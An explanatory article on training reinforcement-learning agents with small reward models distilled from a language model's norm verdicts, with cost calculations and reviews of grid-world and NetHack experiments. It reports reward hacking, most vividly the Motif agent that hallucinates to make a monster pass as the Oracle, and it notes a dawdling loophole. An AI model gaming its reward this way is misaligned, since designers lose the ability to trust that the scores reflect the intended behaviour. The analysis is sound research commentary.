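# Distilling Language-Model Norm Judgments into Fast Reward Models

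## Why a language model's verdicts are compressed into a small model

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a game player or a chatbot, observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, a word also used for the agent being trained. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal in the standard way, as finding the policy with the largest total reward over time, where a discount factor shrinks later rewards.

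Training does not push an agent toward behavior that its reward leaves out. The reward usually omits social and moral norms because nobody has written them down as a formula. An engineer can instead describe the agent's action in words, ask a large language model whether it breaks a norm, and subtract from the reward if the answer is yes. Doing this at each of several million training steps is slow and expensive, so the usual remedy is to collect a limited number of verdicts and train a small, fast model to reproduce them, which is called distillation. *RM-Distiller* (2026) describes distillation as the prevailing practice for reward models in general, the models that supply reward when no formula does.

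### The robot and the bedroom

For example, someone in the kitchen might ask a household robot to fetch their medicine from a bathroom cabinet. The robot can get to the bathroom through the corridor or, faster, through a bedroom where another person is asleep. If the reward is 1 for a delivery minus 0.01 for each step, the robot will learn to go through the bedroom.

The fix adds a norm critic: a large language model that receives a description of the state and the action and returns a verdict on whether the action breaches a norm. The combined reward is then

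R(s, a) = T(s, a) − λ · v(s, a)

where s is the state, a the action, T the task reward, and v the verdict (1 for a breach, 0 for an acceptable action, or a probability in between). The weight λ, a positive number, sets how much task reward a breach costs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, use a reward of this form in a simulated community where newcomers lose reward for breaking local rules. The idea predates language-model critics. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) pairs the task reward with a second function that punishes violations, and there formal logic decides what counts as one. In NormGym, too, a programmed rule issues the sanction. A household has no such program, and the language model stands in for it.

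The penalty has to apply at every step because the outcome doesn't reveal whether the agent broke a norm along the way. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 550 simulated everyday scenes in which a compliant and a violating sequence of actions both reach the goal. One of its eleven task types is avoiding private rooms. Without any reminder about norms, three planners (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 45.3% of the 150 trials of this type and respected the norm in only one (0.7%). Stating the rule raised compliance to 71.3%. Because reaching the goal is little evidence that an agent respected the norm, *NormAct* scores the whole action sequence and counts a violation along the way as a failure even when the agent reaches the goal. The result doesn't show that a penalty works, since nobody trained these planners with one.

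A single verdict on the whole trip could in principle also cover the route, but the learning algorithm would then have to work out which of perhaps several hundred steps caused the penalty. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) reports that rewards from AI feedback can ease this credit assignment problem by spreading the signal over the individual steps.

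Small errors in the verdicts can change what the robot learns. Suppose the bedroom route saves 25 steps, worth 0.25, but keeps the robot in the room for three steps, each a violation. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per violation, a correct critic subtracts 0.30, so the corridor route scores 0.05 higher. If the critic misses one violation, the penalty drops to 0.20 and the bedroom route scores higher. The same happens if the critic wrongly flags one acceptable step in the corridor, which subtracts 0.10 from that route's score. Raising λ makes the result less sensitive to missed violations but increases the penalty for every false alarm. If λ is high enough and false alarms are frequent, the robot will learn to stay on its charger.

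The hard cases, which make up the norm boundary, are those in which a small change of context flips the verdict or competent judges disagree. For example, going in is fine if the sleeper has asked to be woken for the medicine. If the person in the kitchen is having an asthma attack, most people would want the robot to take the short route.

### The recipe

The small model that learns from the critic is called the student, or distilled reward model, and the critic is called its teacher.

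1. Collect situations. Run an early version of the policy and save its states and actions, usually as text. The description matters a good deal. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a written account of the relevant objects and people, with no rule stated, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, while retrieving general norms from a database brought it only to 24.5%. A teacher that never learns someone is asleep in the room has little to object to.
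2. Ask the teacher for verdicts. A yes or no is a hard label; a probability or graded score is a soft label. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, obtained soft labels for pairs of texts by reading off the probabilities the teacher assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They asked about every pair twice with the order reversed, because their smallest labelling model favoured the same position in 56% of cases whatever the content (18% for the largest).
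3. Train the student on the labelled cases.
4. Freeze the student, or refresh it from time to time with new labels. The case for refreshing is staleness: as Lee and colleagues explain, the student learned from the early policy's behaviour, and the policy drifts away from that behaviour as it trains.
5. Run reinforcement learning with the student's score in place of v.

The stages can also overlap. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, label experience, train the student and train the policy at the same time. Direct scoring, the alternative to distillation, uses the teacher's verdict as the reward throughout and trains no student.

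Student models can be very small. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) describes models of 150 million and 400 million parameters trained to pick the better of two answers. The larger one scored 89.3% on the safety part of a standard test, where a 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.8%. This is limited evidence about norm critics, because the small models were trained on public preference data rather than a teacher's verdicts, and they saw both answers side by side. The official test does not allow side-by-side comparison, and a robot judging one action at a time cannot provide a pair to compare.

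### Two ways to train the student

For yes-or-no questions the usual training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is binary cross-entropy. For one labelled case it is

loss = −[ q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p) ]

Here q is the teacher's label (1 for a breach, 0 for none, or a probability) and p is the student's probability of a breach. Training averages this loss over all labelled cases. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so the choice between hard and soft labels matters most at the norm boundary. If the teacher's soft label is 0.6, a student that outputs 0.6 has a loss of 0.67 and one that outputs 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. Rounding the label up to 1 changes these losses to 0.51 and 0.01. Hard labels therefore push the student toward certainty in cases where the teacher was unsure. Soft labels avoid this, but a teacher's 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that six people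 in ten would object.

The other common loss uses comparisons. The teacher sees two actions, say knocking at the bedroom door (A) and walking straight in (B), and picks the better one. The student gives each action a score f, and the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores into a probability that A is the better:

P(A over B) = exp f(A) / [ exp f(A) + exp f(B) ] = σ( f(A) − f(B) )

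where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the teacher chose A, the loss is −log σ( f(A) − f(B) ), which shrinks as A's score pulls ahead of B's. When the teacher calls a pair equal, Zheng and colleagues give each ordering half the weight.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The student learns that knocking is better than barging in, but not whether either is a violation. To use such scores as reward, Zheng and colleagues subtract a running average, divide by the running spread and discard everything below a threshold. A norm penalty would need similar calibration. Yes-or-no labels identify violations but don't show how serious they are. Zheng and colleagues note that a classifier with a cut-off gives the same reward to a slightly good observation and a very good one. Similarly, the robot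 would get the same penalty for crossing the bedroom as for going through the drawers.

Yes-or-no labels still look like the better default for norms. Lee and colleagues found that many chatbot responses were equally safe, which made them hard to rank, and had human evaluators rate each response for harm separately. Most of a household robot's daily actions are also equally acceptable, so they would probably be hard to rank too.

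### When the student pays for itself

Let c be the price of one teacher verdict, K the number of verdicts bought for training, D the cost of training the student, u the price of one student score and N the number of steps that need a score. Distillation is cheaper than direct scoring when

K·c + D + N·u < N·c, that is, when N > (K·c + D) / (c − u)

Since u is tiny, the threshold is close to K + D/c. The length of the run has to exceed the number of labels plus the number of teacher calls that the student's training budget would have covered.

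In this example, each verdict takes 750 input tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) and 50 output tokens, and the training run has N = 10 million steps. K is 20,000, about the size of the preference set that *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports using to train a 3-billion-parameter student. The student's costs are guesses of $50 for training and a millionth of a dollar per score. The teacher prices come from the standard rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing*.

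| Teacher | One verdict | Direct scoring, 10 million steps | Distilled, 10 million steps | Break-even run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.01 | $100,000 | $260 | 25,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.004 | $40,000 | $140 | 32,500 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.00021 | $2,100 | $64 | 259,000 steps |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0001 | $1,000 | $62 | 525,000 steps |

With a strong teacher, the cost gap is so wide that the guesses hardly matter. Relabeling with Opus 5.5 and retraining the student about 300 times would cost as much as direct scoring, so cost is a poor reason to leave a student out of date. With the cheapest teacher, the costs of distillation and direct scoring are much closer than they used to be. Lee and colleagues, at 2023 prices, put one GPT-4 comparison of two summaries at about $0.06, against $0.67 for a human label. The same pair of calls now costs around $0.009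 on Opus 5.5 and $0.0002 on Haiku 5.5. The $50 estimate also excludes engineering time. Adding $3,000 for that to D moves the break-even point with Haiku 5.5 to about 31 million steps, which is high enough that many projects should simply call the teacher.

It may also be wrong to compare the two methods using the same teacher, because a team that can't afford $40,000 would score directly with a cheaper model. Cheaper models can be worse judges. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the largest labelling model agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. They also point out that a teacher used only for labelling can be larger, since nobody calls it during reinforcement learning. On the figures above, distilling Opus 5.5 costs $140, while scoring directly with Haiku 5.5 costs $1,000. Whether distillation also gives better rewards depends on how much the student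 loses in copying the teacher.

Pan observes that the cost of a large reward model in training is a one-time expense, which repeated use of the finished policy pays back. A company that will sell a hundred thousand robots may not care about $40,000. But if a critic keeps checking actions after training, its cost recurs for as long as the robots run.

Waiting time is a separate constraint. If the teacher answers in one second and the student in a millisecond, ten million calls made one after another take 116 days with the teacher and just under three hours with the student. But the learning algorithm only needs the rewards when it updates the policy, so it can send many requests at once. With 200 calls in parallel, the teacher takes 14 hours, but the bill is still $40,000. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell "batch" services, which are slower but half the price. These suit the labelling stage,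 where no policy update is waiting for the results. With an open model on rented hardware, time and price are harder to separate, because the price is for machine time, and processing many requests together reduces the machine time needed.

Parallel calls stop helping once the simulator produces steps faster than any affordable number of calls can judge them. Zheng and colleagues consider it infeasible to query the language model for every observation in the many applications that involve millions or billions of them. In their own system, the model could label well under 0.1% of the agent's observations. At the prices above, judging a billion steps would cost $4 million on Opus 5.5 and $100,000 on Haiku 5.5.

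These calculations don't show how good the student's reward is. The experiments that follow bear on three questions, though many concern helpfulness, safety filtering or mathematics because few researchers have applied the method to norms. The first is what the teacher's verdicts cost in practice, and how few of them a policy can learn from. The second is how much accuracy the student loses at the norm boundary, where it adds copying errors to the mistakes it inherits from the teacher. The third is whether exploitation, also called reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without behaving any better, is easier against the student than against the original critic.

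## Agents rewarded directly by a language model's moral verdicts

Experiments with direct scoring show what a policy can learn from the teacher's own verdicts and how many verdicts it uses. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, tested direct scoring on 10×10 grids, with GPT-3.5 as the norm critic.

### A score for every event

The outermost squares are walls, which leaves at most 64 to walk on. The agent has to pick up a key and reach an exit, which earns it 100, and it loses a little at every step. Some squares hold items, and Wang wrote a short phrase in advance for the consequence of touching each one, such as "breaking a vase". Wang prompts GPT-3.5 to act as a socially and morally aware person and give its reasoning and a score from −10 (most undesired) to 10. That score is the reward for touching the item. The prompt doesn't include the grid, the agent's position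 or its goal.

The scores also guide exploration. Before each move, the agent receives the scores of any items on neighboring squares, and it avoids an item with a negative score n with probability |n|/10. For example, it avoids a vase scored −3 30% of the time. When one vase was on the shortest path, the agent trained with the scores never touched it. An agent trained without them hit the vase in 215 of 300 evaluation episodes.

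Adding up the scores caused trouble in another grid, where one route breaks ten vases and the other kills a person. Breaking the vases gets a total penalty of 30 points, while the death gets 10, the most the scale allows, so killing the person has the smaller penalty. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but the scale can't represent how much worse a death is. A student model that copied the scores perfectly would have the same problem.

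To fix this, Wang had GPT-3.5 compare whole trajectories. After every ten episodes, the program picked two past trajectories at random, listed their events and asked which was better, then slightly raised the value of every action in the preferred one. By the end of the run, the agent had stopped taking the deadly route. It's hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed, because Wang writes that the agent was breaking ten vases in almost every trajectory at the start.

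To check the scores, Wang asked 15 people to rate five events. GPT-3.5's scores matched the average rating or fell within the spread of answers for every event except eating in public, where its score was for eating in a restaurant and some of the people had public transport in mind. Five events are too few to establish much, but there is better evidence for a later model. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5's ratings explained 89% of the variation in average human ratings across 555 everyday scenarios. However, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations based on matching human judgments may not adequately assess the moral reasoning needed in real deployment.

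### Five traditions, one reward

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use moral feedback to fine-tune an agent that can already do its task. GPT-4o-mini generates this feedback from the perspectives of five traditions: consequentialist ethics (outcomes), deontological ethics (duties and rules), virtue ethics (character), care ethics (relationships) and social justice ethics (fairness). The journal version is *AMULED* (2026).

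In one of the two tasks, a robot crosses an 8 by 8 grid to fetch milk. The grid also holds five crying babies and six sleeping ones. The robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by passing through its square.

1. A program describes the state in words: where the robot, the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby are, and which four moves are possible.
2. The prompt describes all five traditions and tells the model to give one of them a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The model reasons in writing and ends with a probability for each move, summing to 1. These are the belief values.
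3. The program repeats this for the other four traditions, so every decision takes five calls.
4. An aggregation rule merges the five lists into one.
5. The merged belief in the robot's chosen move becomes the shaping reward, an extra reward that steers the agent toward the norms.

The belief values are numbers that the model writes down, and they may be unreliable. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident, and they study that tendency in moral dilemmas.

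### Merging the five opinions

The aggregation rule comes from a 2019 method for combining readings from sensors that disagree. For example, when the household robot chooses between the corridor and the bedroom, four traditions might each put 0.7 on the corridor and 0.3 on the bedroom, while the consequentialist tradition might put 0.2 on the corridor and 0.8 on the bedroom because the medicine would arrive sooner.

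The rule first measures how far apart the opinions are, using the Belief Jensen-Shannon divergence:

BJS(m₁, m₂) = H( (m₁ + m₂) / 2 ) − ½ H(m₁) − ½ H(m₂)

m₁ and m₂ are two lists of belief values, and H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is zero when all the belief is on one action and largest when it is spread evenly. Identical lists have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the consequentialist has a divergence of 0.133 from each of the other four, so its average divergence is also 0.133. Each of the other four has an average divergence of 0.033.

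A tradition's credibility is 1 divided by its average distance, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. The consequentialist gets 0.059 and the others 0.235 each. (If all five agreed exactly, this would divide by zero, so the program needs a special case.) The rule then multiplies each credibility by e raised to the power H, which gives slightly more weight to less certain opinions, and rescales again. The final weights are 0.053 for the consequentialist and 0.237 for each of the others. The weighted average belief in the corridor is

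4 × 0.237 × 0.7 + 0.053 × 0.2 = 0.674

Finally, Dempster's rule of combination, from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, merges this average with itself four times. In general the rule can handle belief assigned to sets of actions. When every belief concerns a single action, as here, it simply multiplies the beliefs and rescales them, so four rounds amount to a fifth power:

0.674⁵ / (0.674⁵ + 0.326⁵) = 0.974

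The corridor earns a reward of 0.97 and the bedroom 0.03, where a plain average of the five opinions would have given 0.60 and 0.40. Discounting the consequentialist opinion accounts for little of this difference, and most of it comes from the fifth power. Even five identical opinions of 0.6 would produce 0.88. Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent and treats their agreement as corroboration, but one language model wrote all five opinions. This is odd in a method meant to handle moral uncertainty, because the rewards make cases at the norm boundary look nearly settled to the policy. A student trained on the merged values would learn something close to hard labels.

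The reward during fine-tuning is

r = b(a) − λ · D(π_new ‖ π_base)

where b(a) is the merged belief in the chosen action and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the original policy's. The task reward is gone, and only the penalty for drifting keeps the robot at its job. Dubey and colleagues got the best trade-off at λ = 2.5, which is a strong leash. If the original robot chose the bedroom nine times in ten, the best compromise for that decision on its own would raise the corridor's share only from 10% to about 14%. The milk grid is more forgiving, since it has 3,432 equally short routes. The belief is also never negative, so each extra step adds a little reward, a loophole that a policy could exploit by dawdling.

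### Whether five opinions beat one

The other task is to drive a car along a five-lane road for 300 steps, avoiding collisions and rescuing elderly women trapped in traffic. The car rescues a woman by driving through her position. The table gives averages per episode.

| Source of reward | Steps to milk | Crying babies soothed | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
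| Task only | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Task plus handwritten norm reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Five traditions, merged as above | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Five traditions, majority vote | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Care ethics alone | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| "Moral agent", no tradition named | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

When rewarded directly by the language model's verdicts, the robot woke an average of 0.6 babies instead of 3.8 and took almost no extra steps. A handwritten reward did even better on the grid, but on the road it led to six times as many collisions as the merged verdicts did, because its weights were hard to set by hand.

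The evidence for the elaborate merging rule is weaker. A simple majority vote did about as well on every measure in the table, and it did better on lane changes, the only measure with a statistically significant difference. On the milk grid, care ethics alone did as well as all five traditions together, with a fifth of the calls. On the road, adding the other four traditions cut collisions from 3.5 to 2.0.

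The choice of critic mattered more. Collisions rose to 16.1 when Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, replaced GPT-4o-mini. Asking for a "moral agent" without naming a tradition also did badly, which suggests that a short, generic instruction specifies norms poorly.

Dubey and colleagues also report beating "human" feedback, but that feedback came from a program that followed ethical rules. They leave the question of whether people would approve of these agents' choices for later research.

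### Counting the calls

Neither Wang nor Dubey and colleagues report the number of model calls or mention caching (storing answers for reuse). Estimates of that number based on their setups differ enormously depending on whether the program caches answers.

Wang's run with the vases and the person lasted about 5,300 training episodes, or about 160,000 steps at perhaps 30 moves per episode. If the program called the language model whenever a vase broke, it would make up to ten calls per episode, or 53,000 in total. But the prompt contains only the phrase, so a program that stored the verdicts would need just two calls, one for the vase and one for the person. The trajectory comparisons add around 300 calls.

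Dubey and colleagues trained the original agent for 500,000 steps but don't state how long the fine-tuning lasted. If it also lasted 500,000 steps, five verdicts per step would require 2.5 million calls to the language model. If each of their 50 replicates was a separate training run, one version of the method would have required 125 million calls, so they probably either fine-tuned for much less time or reused stored answers.

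Caching would greatly reduce the number of language-model calls on the milk grid. Suppose the babies start in the same places every episode. The robot can be on any of 63 squares before it reaches the milk. For each square, there are at most 16 combinations of the nearest crying baby and the number still crying, and 7 possibilities for the nearest sleeping baby, including there being none. That makes at most 7,056 different prompts per tradition, or about 35,000 calls for all five.

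The last two rows below assume a grid with a thousand times as many squares, and training and items that grow in proportion.

| | Vases and person | Milk |
|---|---|---|
| Calls without caching | 53,000 | 2.5 million |
| Calls with caching | 2 | up to 35,000 |
| Thousandfold grid, without caching | 53 million | 2.5 billion |
| Thousandfold grid, with caching | 2 | 35 million or more |

At the earlier price of $0.004 per verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, 2.5 billion calls would cost $10 million. On Claude Haiku 5.5 they would cost $250,000, four-fifths of it from using five traditions instead of one. The actual cost would be higher, because Dubey and colleagues use prompts of up to 2,000 tokens and ask for written reasoning, while the earlier price assumed 750 tokens in and 50 out. Caching would also help less than the table indicates, because the milk prompt states how many babies are still crying.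 On the larger grid that number could be anything up to 5,000, so few prompts would repeat.

Wang's design avoids all this because its verdicts ignore the surroundings, which often determine whether an action breaks a norm. Adding ten yes-or-no details about the bedroom, such as whether the sleeper has asked to be woken, would turn one event into 1,024 different prompts. A student model is useful here because, unlike a cache, it can generalize to descriptions nobody has labelled.

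### What the large critic offers

A large critic can use context from its prompt, and a designer can change the norm by rewriting a sentence. In Wang's third grid, the items stand for taking a shower, eating a hamburger and changing clothes. When the prompt placed these events in public, the trained agent went for the hamburger but avoided showering and changing clothes. When the prompt placed them in private, with the same grid, it went for all three.

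A small classifier trained on the public verdicts would keep penalizing the shower until somebody relabelled the data and retrained it. Both steps are cheap at the prices given earlier, but it is harder to check that the classifier has learned the new norm in unusual cases. With direct scoring, someone still has to retrain the policy, since the finished agent makes no calls to the critic, and the new prompt makes every stored verdict useless.

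The critic can also output an explanation of its judgment, unlike a classifier that outputs one number. Dubey and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o-mini's explanation stated that a baby was sleeping to the right and that waking it would go against the moral goals, but the model still chose to go right because the milk was closer that way. Going up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk without waking anyone. The larger GPT-4o did better with a similar prompt. A reader can spot this mistake in the explanation, but a student trained only on the belief values would copy the mistake without the text that reveals it.

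## Training on a tiny fraction of labelled steps in NetHack

Direct scoring remains practical in small worlds. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model produces a reward at every step while an agent learns to pick up a key and open a door on a small grid. NetHack, a computer game from 1987, is far larger. The player explores a dungeon level by level, fights monsters and collects treasure. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, and training runs last for billions of steps.

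Motif and ONI train NetHack agents on scores from a student model, while a language model labels a small share of events. It labels them by whether they help the player make progress, not by whether they follow norms. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how much labelling is needed than about the accuracy of moral verdicts.

### Motif: label first, then freeze

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used the short messages that NetHack prints on 10% to 20% of game screens, such as "The door opens."

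1. They trained an ordinary agent to maximize the game score, ten times over and for a billion steps each time, and saved about 10 million observations along the way.
2. They drew 500,000 pairs of observations and asked Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which message showed more progress. The model first wrote down what it knew about NetHack and analyzed both messages. It could also prefer neither.
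3. They trained a student on these preferences with the pairwise loss. The student is a small network that reads a message character by character and outputs a score.
4. They froze the student and trained new agents on its scores.

The agent doesn't receive the student's score f directly. Its reward for a message m is

r(m) = f(m) / N(m)³ if f(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where ε is the median score and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Without this count the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking out armor and weapons that its controls didn't let it use.

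An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Agents trained on both the student's reward and the task reward found the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in about 30% of games. Earlier agents trained without human demonstrations had failed at this task.

However, these agents almost never left the first level. They learned to kill a yellow mold, eat its corpse to hallucinate, and then stand peacefully beside a monster until it looked like the Oracle. The environment's programmed check accepted this. The loophole was in the task reward, and the student made the agent capable enough to find it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes that nobody should assume an environment is free of such hacks, because a stronger search may find exploits that weaker ones missed.

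When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the teacher's prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The new wording changed the teacher's labels, which changed the student trained on them and then the agent's strategy. Norm prompts can also be phrased in many ways, and a designer might discover which differences in phrasing matter only after training the policy.

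Motif needs varied experience for the teacher to label before it can train the student. Zheng and colleagues object that collecting this experience usually requires a reward that already works, which the student was supposed to provide. In the household case, the teacher would have nothing useful to label until somebody had a robot that could already get around the house and sometimes met sleeping people.

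It is less clear how many labels Motif needs. Performance barely dropped with about 100,000 pairs and collapsed with a few tens of thousands. But Klissarov and colleagues shrank the dataset by removing the highest-scoring games, or both the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so the collapse may be due as much to the loss of certain situations as to having fewer labels.

### ONI: label while the agent plays

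ONI, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, collects its labels during training and needs no earlier dataset. One machine runs 480 copies of the game and updates the policy. A second machine runs Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model from the driving task. (In the published version, Zheng and colleagues note that both jobs can share a machine if it has the capacity.)

Labelling is asynchronous, so the game never waits for the language model. When the agent meets a message without a label, the program queues the message and continues with the student's current reward. The label server labels the queued messages, and the program adds these labels to a table. A student that needs training learns from this table while the policy is also learning. Until 25,000 labels have arrived, the program updates the student only a little at a time so that it doesn't overfit the first few.

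The queue is last-in-first-out, so the server always takes the newest message. Zheng and colleagues chose this for simplicity and mention selection by uncertainty as an alternative. Taking the newest first keeps the labels close to what the current policy is doing, which should reduce staleness. But if the server never catches up, an older message can wait indefinitely, and for a norm critic that message might describe a rare and serious violation.

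On an A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU), the system runs about 32,000 steps a second without labelling, 30,000 with labelling, and 26,000 when it also trains a classifier. Training this student classifier slows the run more than querying the teacher does, because the teacher has its own hardware.

### Three students

The simplest student is a lookup table, which Zheng and colleagues call retrieval. For a message c,

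r(c) = the stored label (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful), or 0 if c has no label yet

The table can't generalize, so an unlabelled event gets the default value. For a helpful event, this only means a missing bonus, but if the labels marked norm breaches, every unlabelled breach would go undetected.

The second student is a binary classifier. It estimates the probability p(c) that the teacher would call the message helpful, and the reward is

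r(c) = 1 if p(c) > η, and 0 otherwise

with the cut-off η set at 0.5. The classifier can score a message that resembles a labelled one without matching it exactly.

The third is a ranking model trained on pairs, as in Motif. It reads the game state as well as the message and gives each observation o a score f(o). The reward is

r(o) = z if z > ν, and 0 otherwise, where z = (f(o) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the running average and spread of the scores. Zheng and colleagues set ν to 0, so only observations that score above average receive a reward. For all three students, the program divides this reward by N(c)³, as Motif does, multiplies the result by a weight between 0.05 and 0.5, and adds it to the task reward.

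On the three tasks where the game gives a reward only at the end (finding the Oracle, and reaching the staircase on the third or fourth level), an agent with no student failed completely, while agents with any of the three students made clear progress. The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle. The lookup table did slightly worse than the classifier, and the ranking model did no better than the classifier despite its finer scores.

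Changing the classifier's cut-off made little difference because its probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues attribute these extreme probabilities to querying the language model only once per message, which gives each message a single hard label. This did no visible harm in NetHack, but in borderline norm judgments it would hide cases where a second query might have returned the opposite label.

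The ranking model failed to learn when the program drew its pairs from a list with only one copy of each message. The blank message, which the agent sees constantly, was then no more likely to be drawn than any other message in the list of about 70,000. The model learned once the program kept the duplicates. A norm student would probably also need plenty of labels for routine actions such as walking along the corridor, since a false alarm there would affect the reward many times a day.

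### What 0.04% means

Over a run of two billion steps, lasting 19 to 20 hours, a single A100 running Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages. That is one label for every 2,500 steps, or 0.04%. On an older V100 the share was at most 0.02%. Labelling every step would take the A100 server

810,000 labels / 19.5 hours ≈ 41,500 labels an hour

2,000,000,000 steps / 41,500 ≈ 48,000 hours ≈ 5.5 years

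Keeping up with the game at 32,000 steps a second would take about 2,800 such servers.

Most steps don't need a label of their own, so this overstates the teacher's work. If 10% to 20% of screens carry a message, as Klissarov and colleagues found, there are 200 to 400 million messages to label, and one server would take 7 to 13 months to label them all. But most are repeats, and ONI doesn't label the same message twice. The 70,000 distinct messages in the failed ranking run would take less than two hours. A more successful agent sees more of the game and so probably meets more distinct messages, but even two million would take only two days.

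The labels therefore cover far more than 0.04% of the agent's experience. Once the server has labelled "You find a hidden passage", that label applies every time the message appears. Zheng and colleagues say this repetition is probably why a plain table did so well.

A norm critic's inputs would repeat much less often, because its verdicts depend on context that varies from case to case, as in the bedroom example. NetHack also displays messages describing its important events, while a robot may violate a norm without producing any message. If the description has to include the whole situation at every step, the estimate of five and a half years is more accurate, and the student has to generalize.

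### How few labels are enough

To simulate a smaller budget, Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded most of the labels before they reached the lookup table. With 1% of the labels left, the lookup table's performance fell sharply, while the classifier's stayed about the same as with all of them. With 10% left, neither method's performance fell comparably. The table below converts these budgets into time and money, using the A100 server's speed and the earlier price of $0.004 per verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. It assumes that the runs with fewer labels started from the usual 810,000.

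| What gets a label | Labels | Time on one Llama 3.1 8B server | Price on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 billion | 5.5 years | $8 million |
| Every step with a message | 200–400 million | 7–13 months | $0.8–1.6 million |
| ONI's full run | 810,000 | 19.5 hours | $3,240 |
| 10% of those labels | 81,000 | 2 hours | $324 |
| 1% of those labels | 8,100 | 12 minutes | $32 |

The real prices would be somewhat higher, because ONI also prompts the model for a short written analysis. If 8,100 labels are enough, there is little reason to save money on the teacher. A team could use the strongest model available, query it several times about each case and record how often its verdicts agree.

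The experiment doesn't show that 8,100 labels collected at the start would be enough, because the labels that survived the cut came from all stages of training. The content of the labels may also matter little on these tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested a method that uses no language-model verdicts. It represents each word as a list of numbers, adds up the lists for the message and for a written goal, and rewards messages whose total is similar to the goal's. This method performed nearly as well as Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, but without the count N it never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested. Much of the benefit on these tasks may therefore come from rewarding new events of roughly the right kind, which a student model could learn from very few labels. Recognizing borderline norm violations would probably take more labels.

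Using four V100s for labelling instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels but didn't significantly change performance on the game score or the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many of the labels were redundant.

Zheng and colleagues also found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as Motif's teacher on the same two tasks. Klissarov and colleagues had found that larger teachers led to more successful agents, but they used the older Llama 2 models. It seems that a teacher only has to be good enough for the question, and that Llama 3.1 8B was already good enough to judge NetHack messages. The same 8B model did badly as a moral critic in the driving task, so its success in NetHack is a poor reason to trust it with norms.

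The form of the question may also matter. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* compares rewards that a language model gives directly, as a score from 0 to 5, with rewards from a student trained on the model's pairwise preferences. The two did almost equally well on simple web tasks, but the student's rewards did much better on NetHack. The comparison both changes the question and adds a student, so it isn't clean evidence that distillation improves a teacher's judgments.

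### When the student is too slow

When training runs at tens of thousands of steps a second, even a small language model can slow it down. Zheng and colleagues tried a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, in the comparison method described above. On a V100, speed fell from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even with the encoder's results stored for reuse. Without stored results, the system ran about 100 times slower than it had originally. Two billion steps take 20 hours at the original speed, more than two weeks with stored results, and nearly three months without them.

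ONI's own classifier avoids this by being tiny. It has five convolutional layers, which scan the message for patterns of characters, followed by three ordinary layers. The reward models described earlier, with 150 million parameters or more, would probably be too slow here, although they would suit a chatbot, which takes far longer to produce each response. A fast simulator therefore limits the student's size as well as the number of labels, and a very small network may lack the capacity for verdicts that depend on context.

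### Opposed goals and a pet

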